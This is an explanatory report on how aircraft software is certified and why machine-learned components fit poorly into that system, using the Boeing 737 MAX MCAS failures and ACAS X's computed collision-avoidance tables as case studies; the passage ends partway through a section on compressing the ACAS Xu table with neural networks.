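# Airworthiness certification and military qualification of AI in aircraft, with test laboratories and regulatory sandboxes

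## How aircraft software is approved, and why machine learning does not fit

An aircraft is airworthy when it, with all its systems, is fit to fly safely in the conditions for which an authority has approved it. It may not enter service until that authority has accepted evidence of this. For civil aircraft, the authority is a public regulator, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The regulator certifies a design by formally finding that it meets the regulator's safety rules. Much of the evidence now concerns software, and the rules for software are based on the assumption that people wrote the program from written requirements.

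In machine learning, by contrast, engineers choose a mathematical model with many adjustable numbers, feed it examples, and let an algorithm adjust the numbers until the model's outputs match the examples. A machine-learned component is a system part that gets its behaviour from data in this way. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, aircraft and avionics designers wanted to use such components first for complex algorithms and image processing, but the industry lacked a method for assuring their safety.

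### From a type certificate to a number

A manufacturer with a new airliner applies for a type certificate, which approves the design. Each aircraft built to that design then receives its own airworthiness certificate. *Aircraft Certification* (Sovero, 2026) describes a US process of up to eight phases under Part 21 of the federal aviation regulations, with the standards for airliners in Part 25. The burden of proof lies with the applicant, who proposes a means of compliance for each rule (a method the authority accepts for showing that the rule is met), does the analyses and tests, and submits the results to the authority, which decides whether they are enough.

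The most important rule for electronic systems is section 25.1309, which requires failures with worse outcomes to be rarer. The applicant starts with a hazard assessment, which examines what would happen if each function of the aircraft stopped or went wrong. The effects of one or more failures on the aircraft and its occupants are called failure conditions. The FAA's guidance on the rule, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), ranks them by severity. A minor failure condition slightly raises the crew's workload. A major one cuts safety margins significantly and may injure someone. A hazardous one may overload the crew so badly that they can't be relied on, or may kill a small number of people. A catastrophic one kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Major conditions may occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours, hazardous ones once in ten million, and catastrophic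 ones once in a billion.

The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours comes from rough estimates by the British regulators who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that roughly a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. They therefore allowed one per ten million hours for all such causes together. Adding up every hazard to check it against that total proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, or one per billion hours. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

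The figure involves guesswork, but it is not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that a critical system that just meets it would still have about a one-in-ten chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many such systems. The FAA treats its numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

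### One function through the standards

Four industry documents cover the process from identifying hazards to finishing the product. SAE International, an engineering society, publishes ARP4761, on methods of safety assessment, and ARP4754, on the development of aircraft and systems. RTCA, an American standards body, publishes DO-178C for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same texts as ED-12C and ED-80. The authorities recognise all four as acceptable means of compliance, but they are not law, and an applicant may propose an alternative, though few would.

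Suppose a function guides an airliner down to the runway in fog. Engineers use the methods of ARP4761 to assess how severe its failures would be, with classifications given here only for illustration. If guidance is lost, with a warning, while the aircraft is still high, the crew climb away and try again, so the condition is perhaps major. If guidance is wrong, without a warning, a few metres above the ground, the condition is catastrophic and the target probability is one in a billion.

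To meet the safety target, the designers add a monitor that checks the guidance computer. ARP4761 describes fault trees, diagrams that combine the failure rates of parts into a failure rate for the whole system. If the computer fails dangerously once in a million hours, and the chance that the monitor has already failed unnoticed is one in a thousand, the combined failure rate is one in a billion per hour. The FAA uses the same figures in one of its examples.

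That sum covers parts that break, such as a connector that cracks or a capacitor that dries out, and suppliers have failure data for these. Software does not wear out, and engineers have no sound way to assign its errors a probability in the fault tree. Any error is in every copy from the first day, so a second computer running the same program makes the same mistake at the same moment.

ARP4754 fills the gap with the development assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously a function or item must be developed, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Development assurance is the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. According to LDRA, a supplier of software-testing tools, the severity of the failure conditions determines the level, which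 developers then allocate to the underlying hardware and software. Fog guidance gets Level A, with its software developed under DO-178C and its custom chips under DO-254. An item can sometimes have a lower level if a second, independent item backs it up. This is related to runtime assurance, in which a simple trusted monitor takes over from an untrusted function.

### What DO-178C requires

The first edition of DO-178 appeared in 1982 and the current one in December 2011. It lists objectives, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* says the applicant should satisfy every objective for the software's level. The table below shows the FAA's probability target for each level and the number of objectives, as counted by Rapita Systems, another toolmaker. Some objectives require independence, which according to Ansys, a simulation-software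 company, means that someone who did not produce an item has to verify it.

| Worst failure condition | Target per flight hour | Level | Objectives | With independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ or less | A | 71 | 33 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ or less | B | 69 | 21 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ or less | C | 62 | 8 |
| Minor | 10⁻³ or less (no calculation needed) | D | 26 | 5 |
| No safety effect | none | E | 0 | 0 |

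The target in such a table applies to the failure condition, not to the software. Nobody has shown by measurement that Level A software fails less than once in a billion hours.

At Level D, the applicant writes high-level requirements for the software and shows that they comply with the system's requirements, that they are accurate and consistent, and that each traces back to its source. Testers then check the finished program against these high-level requirements, using both normal and abnormal inputs. Little of this requires examining how the program works internally.

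At Level C, developers must also write low-level requirements, detailed enough to code from, and trace them to both the high-level requirements and the source code, so that a reviewer can find out why any line of the program is there. Level C also adds structural coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised. The measure required at this level is statement coverage, which means that tests derived from the requirements must execute every statement. If a statement never runs, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be in the aircraft.

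Level B adds decision coverage, which requires tests to take every branch in the program both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might abandon the landing if the aircraft is below 60 metres and either the altimeters disagree or the radio signal has dropped. These three conditions make eight combinations, but testing four well-chosen ones is enough to meet the requirement. The remaining objective specific to Level A is to check any machine code that the compiler has added and that cannot be traced to the source code.

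DO-178C gives little explanation of why meeting its objectives should make an aircraft safe. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, Holloway set out to reconstruct the missing argument for NASA and the FAA. In his preliminary sorting of the 71 Level A objectives, 21 belong to the main argument that the software is correct, 36 concern how much confidence that argument deserves, and 14 supply context. Statement coverage is in the confidence group because code can be correct even if no test has run it.

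The main argument also depends on the requirements being right, because correct software is safe only if they are. DO-178C leaves ensuring this to the system safety process. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), the project's final report, calls this a foundational reliance on work done elsewhere.

Military aircraft have their own approval systems. In the United States each armed service approves its own aircraft, using criteria from MIL-HDBK-516C. Britain has a Military Aviation Authority, and India a Centre for Military Airworthiness and Certification. The usual term in defence procurement is qualification, which means showing by test and analysis that equipment meets its specification. The customer writes the specification, which may cover range or resistance to jamming as well as safety. Certification, by contrast, is an authority's finding that an aircraft meets safety rules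 the customer did not write. Civil aviation engineers also speak of qualifying equipment, for instance for the vibration and heat that a flight computer must withstand, but a qualified computer is only one item in the case for certifying an aircraft. Military safety targets are also often lower than civil ones. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to a trade-off between protection from the enemy, which depends on sophisticated technology, and protection from the system's own faults, which would call for simple, conservative designs.

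### What testing alone can show

Running the software for a long time and counting failures cannot replace the 71 objectives, because showing that the failure rate is low enough would take too many hours. If a program fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). After a failure-free run, the 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of λ for which that chance is 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

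A thousand hours without a failure therefore support only a claim that the failure rate is no more than about three per thousand hours. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure per billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous running on one machine. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need a thousand years. If one failure occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 billion hours, which does not account for the possibility that correcting the fault introduces another.

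In their 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli ruled out the obvious ways around this. They used a somewhat stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure would be 1.1 million years when testing one copy of the system, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

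They also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that testers find and repair. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take 340,000 years. Across six programs, the equivalent time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Running tests faster than real time helps with a system that handles one input a month, but it helps little with a flight control computer, which handles ten or more a second. Having separate teams write several versions of the program helps only if the versions fail independently, and the experiments gave no reason to assume that they do.

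Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior belief on the evidence. An observer with no prior belief who has seen a program run without failure for some period should give even odds that it will run without failure for the same period again. To conclude that the program's median time to failure is a billion hours, this observer would therefore need to see it run for a billion hours without failure. Less testing is enough only for an observer who was already nearly convinced. After a thousand hours of testing, an observer could conclude that the median is a million hours only by believing that figure before the test began.

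In the certification system, such a belief comes from process: good requirements, reviews, traceability, coverage and independent checks. The FAA lets applicants use development assurance instead of exhaustive testing for integrated or complex systems, because exhaustive testing may be impossible (nobody can determine all the system's states) or impractical (there are too many tests to run). DO-178C also gives no guidance on predicting software reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reproduces the passage, which explains that the available methods did not produce results "in which confidence can be placed".

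Littlewood and Strigini did not think the development process could provide enough assurance either. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds the next time is 11 in 12, which is respectable but far from near-certainty. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the dispute and found the basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but such tests raised doubts about the simulator and about whatever decides whether a test answer is right. They also denied having set any universal limit, since what can be shown depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that quantification is possible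 in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case, and that a developer who merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

Holloway, writing before the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, reported that no fatal commercial accident had been attributed to a software error in about two decades of DO-178B, the previous edition. This record seems to be the strongest argument against sceptics of process evidence, and it is fairly strong. But people designed, reviewed and traced that software in a particular way. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a statistical argument from past products holds only when the new product closely resembles the old ones, and machine-learned components do not closely resemble earlier aircraft software.

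### Where machine learning breaks the chain

In 2019 SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in aviation, with members from industry, the authorities and universities. Its first document, a statement of concerns, was published in April 2021 as SAE AIR6988 and EUROCAE ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which summarizes the statement, describes a gap analysis that reviewed existing standards for systems, software and hardware to find out how and why developers of machine learning cannot rely on them. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation to the FAA, lists three gaps. They are easiest to see in the earlier example of landing in fog, with the radio guidance replaced by a neural network that finds the runway in camera images.

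The network's behaviour comes from its training data. Engineers can still write the top-level requirement, such as that the system must report the runway's position to within a certain number of metres. But they use machine learning because nobody can write down what a runway looks like in every light and from every angle. The training images replace that written description. If they include no runways under snow, a reviewer of the requirements documents will find no error, because everything in the documents is still correct. DO-178C has no objective for the quality of training data, since there was no reason to include one when it was written.

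According to the FAA, conventional certification assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of a system. Training a machine learning model produces a long list of numbers that people cannot understand by reading. Independent review is normally useful because a second person may notice what the first one missed, but neither can find mistakes by reading these numbers.

No one can trace the learned numbers to requirements either. An applicant who treated them as parameter data, a category DO-178C already recognises, would have to show that they are correct and complete. But no requirement specifies what an individual number in a network should be, and each number probably plays some part in the answer to every image.

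Structural coverage is an even worse test of a neural network, because it measures only how much of the code has run, and the difference between a good network and a dangerous one lies entirely in the learned weights. The code that runs a typical network is short, mostly loops that multiply and add, so a single image may execute every statement and give 100% coverage.

Because much of the process evidence is missing or means little, the developer has to rely on testing, which cannot show that the system meets the target. Suppose the network makes no mistake on 100,000 test images. By the rule of 3/n, its error rate could still be as high as three in 100,000 images. At ten images a second, a two-minute approach uses 1,200 images, so at that rate the network would make a mistake on roughly one approach in 28. Designers can do much to reduce this risk outside the network by comparing successive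 images or cross-checking against other sensors. The real error rate may also be far below the bound, but the test has not shown that it is.

Even that modest result holds only if the test images resemble those the camera will capture in service. Littlewood and Strigini had made the same point about ordinary software, that a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. A machine-learned component therefore needs an operational design domain (ODD), a written description of the conditions in which it is meant to work. The ODD for the runway network might cover runway types, approach angles and distances, time of day, weather and the state of the camera lens. Developers use the ODD to decide what data to collect, and testers use it to decide what to sample. The test evidence does not extend beyond the ODD, so the aircraft needs some way to detect when it is outside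 those conditions.

The discussion so far concerns models that stay the same in service. The FAA separates learned AI, whose parameters the designer fixes before the system enters service, from learning AI, which continues to adapt in operation. (Others call these offline and online learning, terms the FAA avoids because they suggest an internet connection.) A fixed model is hard to understand, but the applicant can test it, freeze it, and install the same version in every aircraft. A model that keeps learning changes with each update, so the evidence describes a version that no longer exists. Two aircraft that left the factory identical could come to behave differently. DO-178C requires control of software versions even at Level D, and a type certificate approves one design. The committee's draft standard, ED-324/ARP6983, therefore allows only models that have finished learning before deployment.

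Hazard assessment, failure conditions and probability targets apply to an aircraft function regardless of what performs it, so they still apply to machine learning, and SAE International and EUROCAE retain them. Evidence about the machine learning component itself is still missing, and some of it is produced outside the ordinary certification project, including in test laboratories and regulatory sandboxes. A test laboratory measures an AI-enabled system against stated criteria, independently of its developer. In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try a product under supervision, within limits and for a set time, before or outside full approval.

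## The Boeing 737 MAX: certified software that met the wrong requirements

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading made a flight-control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), repeatedly push the nose down. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017.

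Most of what is publicly known about that approval comes from two reports. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, made up of 28 specialists from the FAA, NASA and the authorities of nine other countries or regions under an independent chairman, wrote *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote the committee's report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), after an 18-month investigation.

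MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning. Investigators traced the crashes to its design and to assumptions about pilots, not to code that departed from its specification. DO-178C relies on the system safety process to produce correct requirements, and that process failed for MCAS. Holloway observed that no fatal commercial accident had come from a software error. This arguably still holds after the MAX, which suggests that the observation covers few of the ways software can contribute to an accident.

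### How MCAS worked and how it grew

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and Boeing found that they tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack, so the aircraft might not meet the FAA's handling rules. MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold.

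The original version of MCAS acted only at high speed, in conditions that airliners rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing extended it to low speeds, with a new limit of 2.5 degrees, because test pilots had found poor handling near the stall. The software change added low-speed values to a lookup table. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the angle-of-attack reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

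The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Angle-of-attack sensors are exposed to damage. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a press count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, jetways or other equipment damaged them on US aircraft. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, although it had already built a more cautious MCAS for an Air Force tanker. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and the pilot could stop the movement by pulling back on the controls.

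### The hazard assessment

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS movement in the normal range of flight as a major failure condition. That rating allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, because the ban on single failures covers only catastrophic conditions. The Indonesian accident report, as quoted by AirInsight, also noted that a "major" rating did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously.

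The rating was hazardous for a wider range of manoeuvres, with a target probability of one in ten million. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, Boeing's assessment met this target by multiplying the probability of a system failure by a one-in-a-thousand probability that the aircraft would be in that part of its operating range. The system itself therefore needed to fail no more than about once in 10,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷). The reviewers thought the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and did not belong in this calculation.

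The formal safety assessment covered revision C of the MCAS requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The reviewers found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after revision C. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, pilots did re-evaluate the hazard in a motion simulator after March 2016, and Boeing kept the rating. Boeing considered high speed the critical case and reasoned that several activations were no worse than one, since the crew would re-trim the aircraft after each.

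Boeing also analyzed combined failures, but it considered the angle-of-attack sensors only in the apparent worst case, with one sensor lost and the other giving a wrong value. It had already rated that combination as catastrophic, so it saw no need to revise the analysis when it added MCAS. Nobody evaluated the milder case of a single sensor giving a wrong value, which happened on both accident flights.

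### Four seconds

Boeing's rating depended on pilots reacting quickly. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait three seconds after recognising a malfunction before they respond, and engineers often add one second for recognition. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seemed to treat this test-flight rule as a prediction that an airline pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or just over one degree in four seconds. Boeing assumed a pilot could easily overcome that much movement.

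At that rate, a single activation would have reached the original 0.6-degree limit in about two seconds, before the pilot was expected to react. Reaching 2.5 degrees took about nine seconds, so after the 2016 redesign the result of even one activation depended on how quickly the pilot reacted.

The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA's figures. The three-second assumption dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. A NASA study of working airline pilots found substantially longer times, even for events the pilots expected. Manufacturers had to justify their assumed recognition time only if it was shorter than one second.

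In a simulator in November 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in internal documents for years but did not tell the FAA, since no rule specifically required it to.

The tests behind the hazard rating were also too simple. Boeing's engineers made the simulator's stabiliser move, and the pilot had to deal only with that movement. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB found that Boeing had not simulated these effects together with the stabiliser movement.

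Three crews faced the real failure, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, the crew countered MCAS several times before switching off the electric trim, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit, and landed safely. The next day, another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, as the FAA had instructed after the first crash, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim. With the electric trim off, pilots must turn a wheel by hand, and the force needed rises with speed and with how far the aircraft is out of trim. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then activated once more.

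The "major" rating depended on ordinary crews promptly recognising the problem amid several alarms, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. The Indonesian investigators, as quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, found that the assumptions about crew response were incorrect and inconsistent with the rating. Some critics blamed the crews. The flight before the Lion Air crash does show that the failure was survivable, but not that ordinary crews would recognise it promptly.

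### Who made the findings

Boeing did much of the checking itself. The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's employees to determine compliance on its behalf, and most aviation authorities have a similar arrangement. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the MAX's certification plans. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers for all of Boeing's airliner programmes.

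The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving two safety assessments relevant to MCAS. It delegated approval of the stabiliser assessment to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the flight control computer assessment because of errors, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft in March.

How much the FAA knew about MCAS is disputed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found minutes from June 2013 in which Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because presenting it as new might bring "greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. On the morning in March 2016 when Boeing's managers approved the redesign that extended MCAS to low speeds, the company's chief technical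 pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the pilot did. Boeing replied that it had told the FAA about the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had observed it in flight tests.

Both accounts may be true, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the information reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The reviewers concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently, and that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They did not object to delegation itself, but they reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

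### A bad regime, or a good one badly applied?

A defender of the existing rules can argue, with considerable evidence, that they would have caught MCAS if Boeing and the FAA had followed them properly. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, but the reviewers found many instances where its process did not meet the standard's objectives. Boeing also relied on pilots before trying to remove the hazard by design, which went against its own instructions, and it never assessed MCAS under the FAA's rule on equipment used by flight crews. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure adds that the fatal dives violated Boeing's internal design requirements for MCAS, so the software did what its detailed logic specified but not what the function was supposed to achieve.

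The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for deciding which requirements applied to the MAX. The MAX was derived from an aircraft first certified in 1967, and the Changed Product Rule requires a manufacturer to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts those changes affect. MCAS was new, but the angle-of-attack sensors were old and MCAS did not affect them. The danger came from the sensors' effect on MCAS, which the rule did not clearly cover. A draft FAA review after the Lion Air crash found gaps in what Boeing had submitted but no "noncompliances".

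The committee's conclusion that two crashes of a compliant aircraft were clear evidence of a fundamentally flawed system goes somewhat too far, since the reviewers questioned whether the MAX complied with several rules. The argument that the rules were badly applied seems strong for the hazard assessment, where better practice was available and Boeing had promised to use it. It is much weaker for pilot reactions, where Boeing could point to the FAA's own guidance. It is mixed for delegation, because the law allowed the FAA to keep the work, but the FAA had too few experienced engineers to do so comfortably.

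### What changed after 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA may no longer delegate findings on an airliner's critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. The Act also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It directs the FAA to require manufacturers to assess the safety of significant design changes using realistic pilot response times, and to update those assessments when the design changes again.

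The FAA has been slow to carry this out. In August 2024 it issued a broad revision of its rules on system safety assessment, including section 25.1309. An advisory group had recommended such a revision in 2001, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to hurry. The revision is mainly about equipment failures, especially hidden ones, and much less about how pilots react. It governs new applications, so airliners approved earlier keep their old certification basis. Another 2024 rule requires aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems, but gives existing manufacturers until 2027 to comply.

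Questions about human behavior have been harder to settle. A working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the recommendations made after the crashes, and its topics still included assumptions about crews, pilot response times and the choice of representative test pilots (GAMA, 2023). An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the scope for retaliation against employees who act for the FAA.

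### What carries over to machine learning

Engineers can learn a good deal from the MAX about the process around a neural network, though little about whether they can assure the network itself. If the hazard rating is too low, even excellent evidence about the training data may support the wrong claim.

Boeing made MCAS far more powerful partly by adding numbers to a lookup table, which is an especially close precedent for retraining a neural network. Retraining can change all of a network's numbers while its code, inputs and written purpose stay the same, so a manufacturer that reassesses safety only when one of those three is changed could miss a large change in behaviour.

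AI systems can also rely on wrong assumptions about how pilots will respond, and Europe's proposed AI rules address human factors too. A designer who expects the crew to catch a neural network's mistakes needs to test ordinary crews with all the alarms the mistake would trigger, or with none if the network would fail silently. Delegating certification work to the manufacturer probably also becomes riskier with AI, because a regulator with few machine-learning specialists will find it harder to check the manufacturer's judgement.

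Other lessons from MCAS do not apply to neural networks. Engineers could understand MCAS by reading its requirements, and one of them found its main weakness by asking a simple question about a sensor. A neural network can fail on an image that looks ordinary to a person, even when every sensor is working. Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors because two vanes seldom fail in the same way at the same time. Adding a second copy of a neural network would not give similar protection, because it would make the same mistakes as the first.

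## ACAS X: collision-avoidance logic produced by a computer and checked by proof

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) warns pilots of an impending mid-air collision and tells them how to avoid it. Like MCAS, it relies on a lookup table, but a computer calculated the values, whereas Boeing's engineers chose the MCAS values themselves. American and European regulators have accepted the airliner version, ACAS Xa, which makes it the nearest accepted precedent for flight logic that nobody wrote line by line. In research on ACAS Xu, a version for uncrewed aircraft, engineers replaced the table with neural networks. Researchers trying to prove properties of machine-learned components have used those networks as a standard test ever since, and the European MLEAP project also used ACAS Xu in its tests.

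### From written rules to computed scores

Large airliners carry an older system, TCAS II, which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and issues an instruction to climb or descend when a collision is close. Congress required it after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, as AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) recounts. Engineers wrote and adjusted its rules over many years, and the reasons for some of them are lost. TCAS II also tends to give false alarms when aircraft fly close together, according to James Kuchar in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025).

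The designers of ACAS X, many of them at Lincoln Laboratory, started from a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions under uncertainty. Its states describe where the two aircraft are and how they are moving, and its actions are the possible advisories. For each state and action, the model gives the probability of every possible next state, since neither the pilot nor the other aircraft is fully predictable. It also assigns a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing an alert and to reversing an earlier advisory.

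A computer then finds the action with the lowest expected total penalty in every state. It uses dynamic programming, which starts at the end of the encounter and works backwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an alert 20. A few seconds before the aircraft pass, the chance of a collision is 1% if the crew carry on and 0.1% if they turn. Carrying on has an expected penalty of 100 points. Turning has an expected penalty of 30, made up of 10 for the remaining risk and 20 for the alert, so turning is better. Now take an earlier state that leads to this one a tenth of the time and otherwise to a safe pass. Waiting has an expected penalty of 3 points (a tenth of 30), while an immediate alert carries at least 20, so the best action is to wait.

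Repeating this calculation for every state fills the table. In flight, the aircraft's computer estimates the current state, looks up the score of each action and picks the best, without doing any optimising. Because sensors are imperfect, it works with several possible states, each with a weight, and compares the weighted scores.

People still decide what the system is for, but they set numerical penalties instead of writing rules. A higher penalty for alerts makes them fewer and later. The designers adjusted the penalties repeatedly until the alerts suited pilots and air traffic control. The model could still assume that pilots react faster than they do, the kind of mistake Boeing made with MCAS, and the computer would then optimize the logic for the wrong reaction times.

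### How regulators accepted the table

RTCA and EUROCAE developed the standard for ACAS Xa together. RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X)* (2018) runs to 1,366 pages. The FAA issued a matching technical standard order, its specification for approving equipment, in February 2020. The International Civil Aviation Organization then added ACAS Xa to its worldwide standards as an alternative to the current TCAS II. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allows airliners in European airspace to carry either system. According to EASA, ACAS Xa is the only ACAS X variant shown to be equivalent to TCAS II in that airspace.

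The ordinary safety rules apply to the new logic. In *Collision Avoidance Systems*, Maggard (2023) explained to equipment makers on the FAA's behalf that a wrong or missing advisory is a hazardous failure condition and a false one is major. Developers must meet Level B of DO-178C where a failure could cause a wrong advisory, or a missing one without warning. However, the FAA accepts a higher probability of failure than usual for that level, because controllers also keep aircraft apart and pilots watch for other aircraft visually.

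A computed table fits the certification system much better than a neural network. The program that reads the table can be ordinary software with ordinary requirements. Unlike a weight in a neural network, each number in the table has a meaning, the expected cost of one action in one state, so another team with the same model and costs could recalculate it and compare. Developers have also run ACAS X through millions of simulated near misses. *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014) applied probabilistic verification to tasks that its researchers had agreed on with the ACAS X team.

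ACAS Xa has hardly any service experience, though, which limits its value as a precedent. According to Maggard, nobody had applied by September 2023 for FAA approval of equipment built to the 2020 order. In June 2026 AIN reported that operators in Europe had not yet deployed ACAS Xa. A product manager at ACSS, apparently the only major avionics company making such equipment, expected it to reach airliners between 2035 and 2040, because the US requirement covers only completely new aircraft types. Bianco, in *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, says that airliners have used the system for years and that neural networks compress its table. AIN's reporting contradicts the first claim, and the published work on compression concerns an early prototype of ACAS Xu.

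Congress may bring the date forward. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington at a height where TCAS II does not issue instructions, killing 67 people. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* notes that the NTSB has since recommended ACAS X for all aircraft that are currently required to carry TCAS, and that investigators thought it could have significantly reduced the risk of that collision.

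ACAS Xu has its own standard, DO-386, which adds turns to the airliner version's climbs and descents, according to sUAS News' *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386* (2021). ACSS plans to certify ACAS Xu equipment in 2027.

### Fitting the table into a small computer

Adding turns made the table enormous. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, in which seven quantities define an encounter:

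- the distance to the other aircraft, known as the intruder
- the direction in which it lies
- the direction in which it is heading
- the speed of the drone carrying the system
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. A grid over the seven quantities has 120 million points, each with five scores, so the table holds 600 million numbers. It takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after the designers thinned it by a factor of 180. Modern hardware could easily store it, but certifying a new aircraft computer is slow and expensive. The team therefore wanted a version small enough for existing computers, which meant less than 120 megabytes.

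The first attempt to compress the table used decision trees, which sort states through a series of yes-or-no questions. Trees of up to 100 megabytes gave a different advisory than the table did in more than 6% of states. A neural network with about 600,000 adjustable numbers needed 2.4 megabytes and differed from the table in 2% of states.

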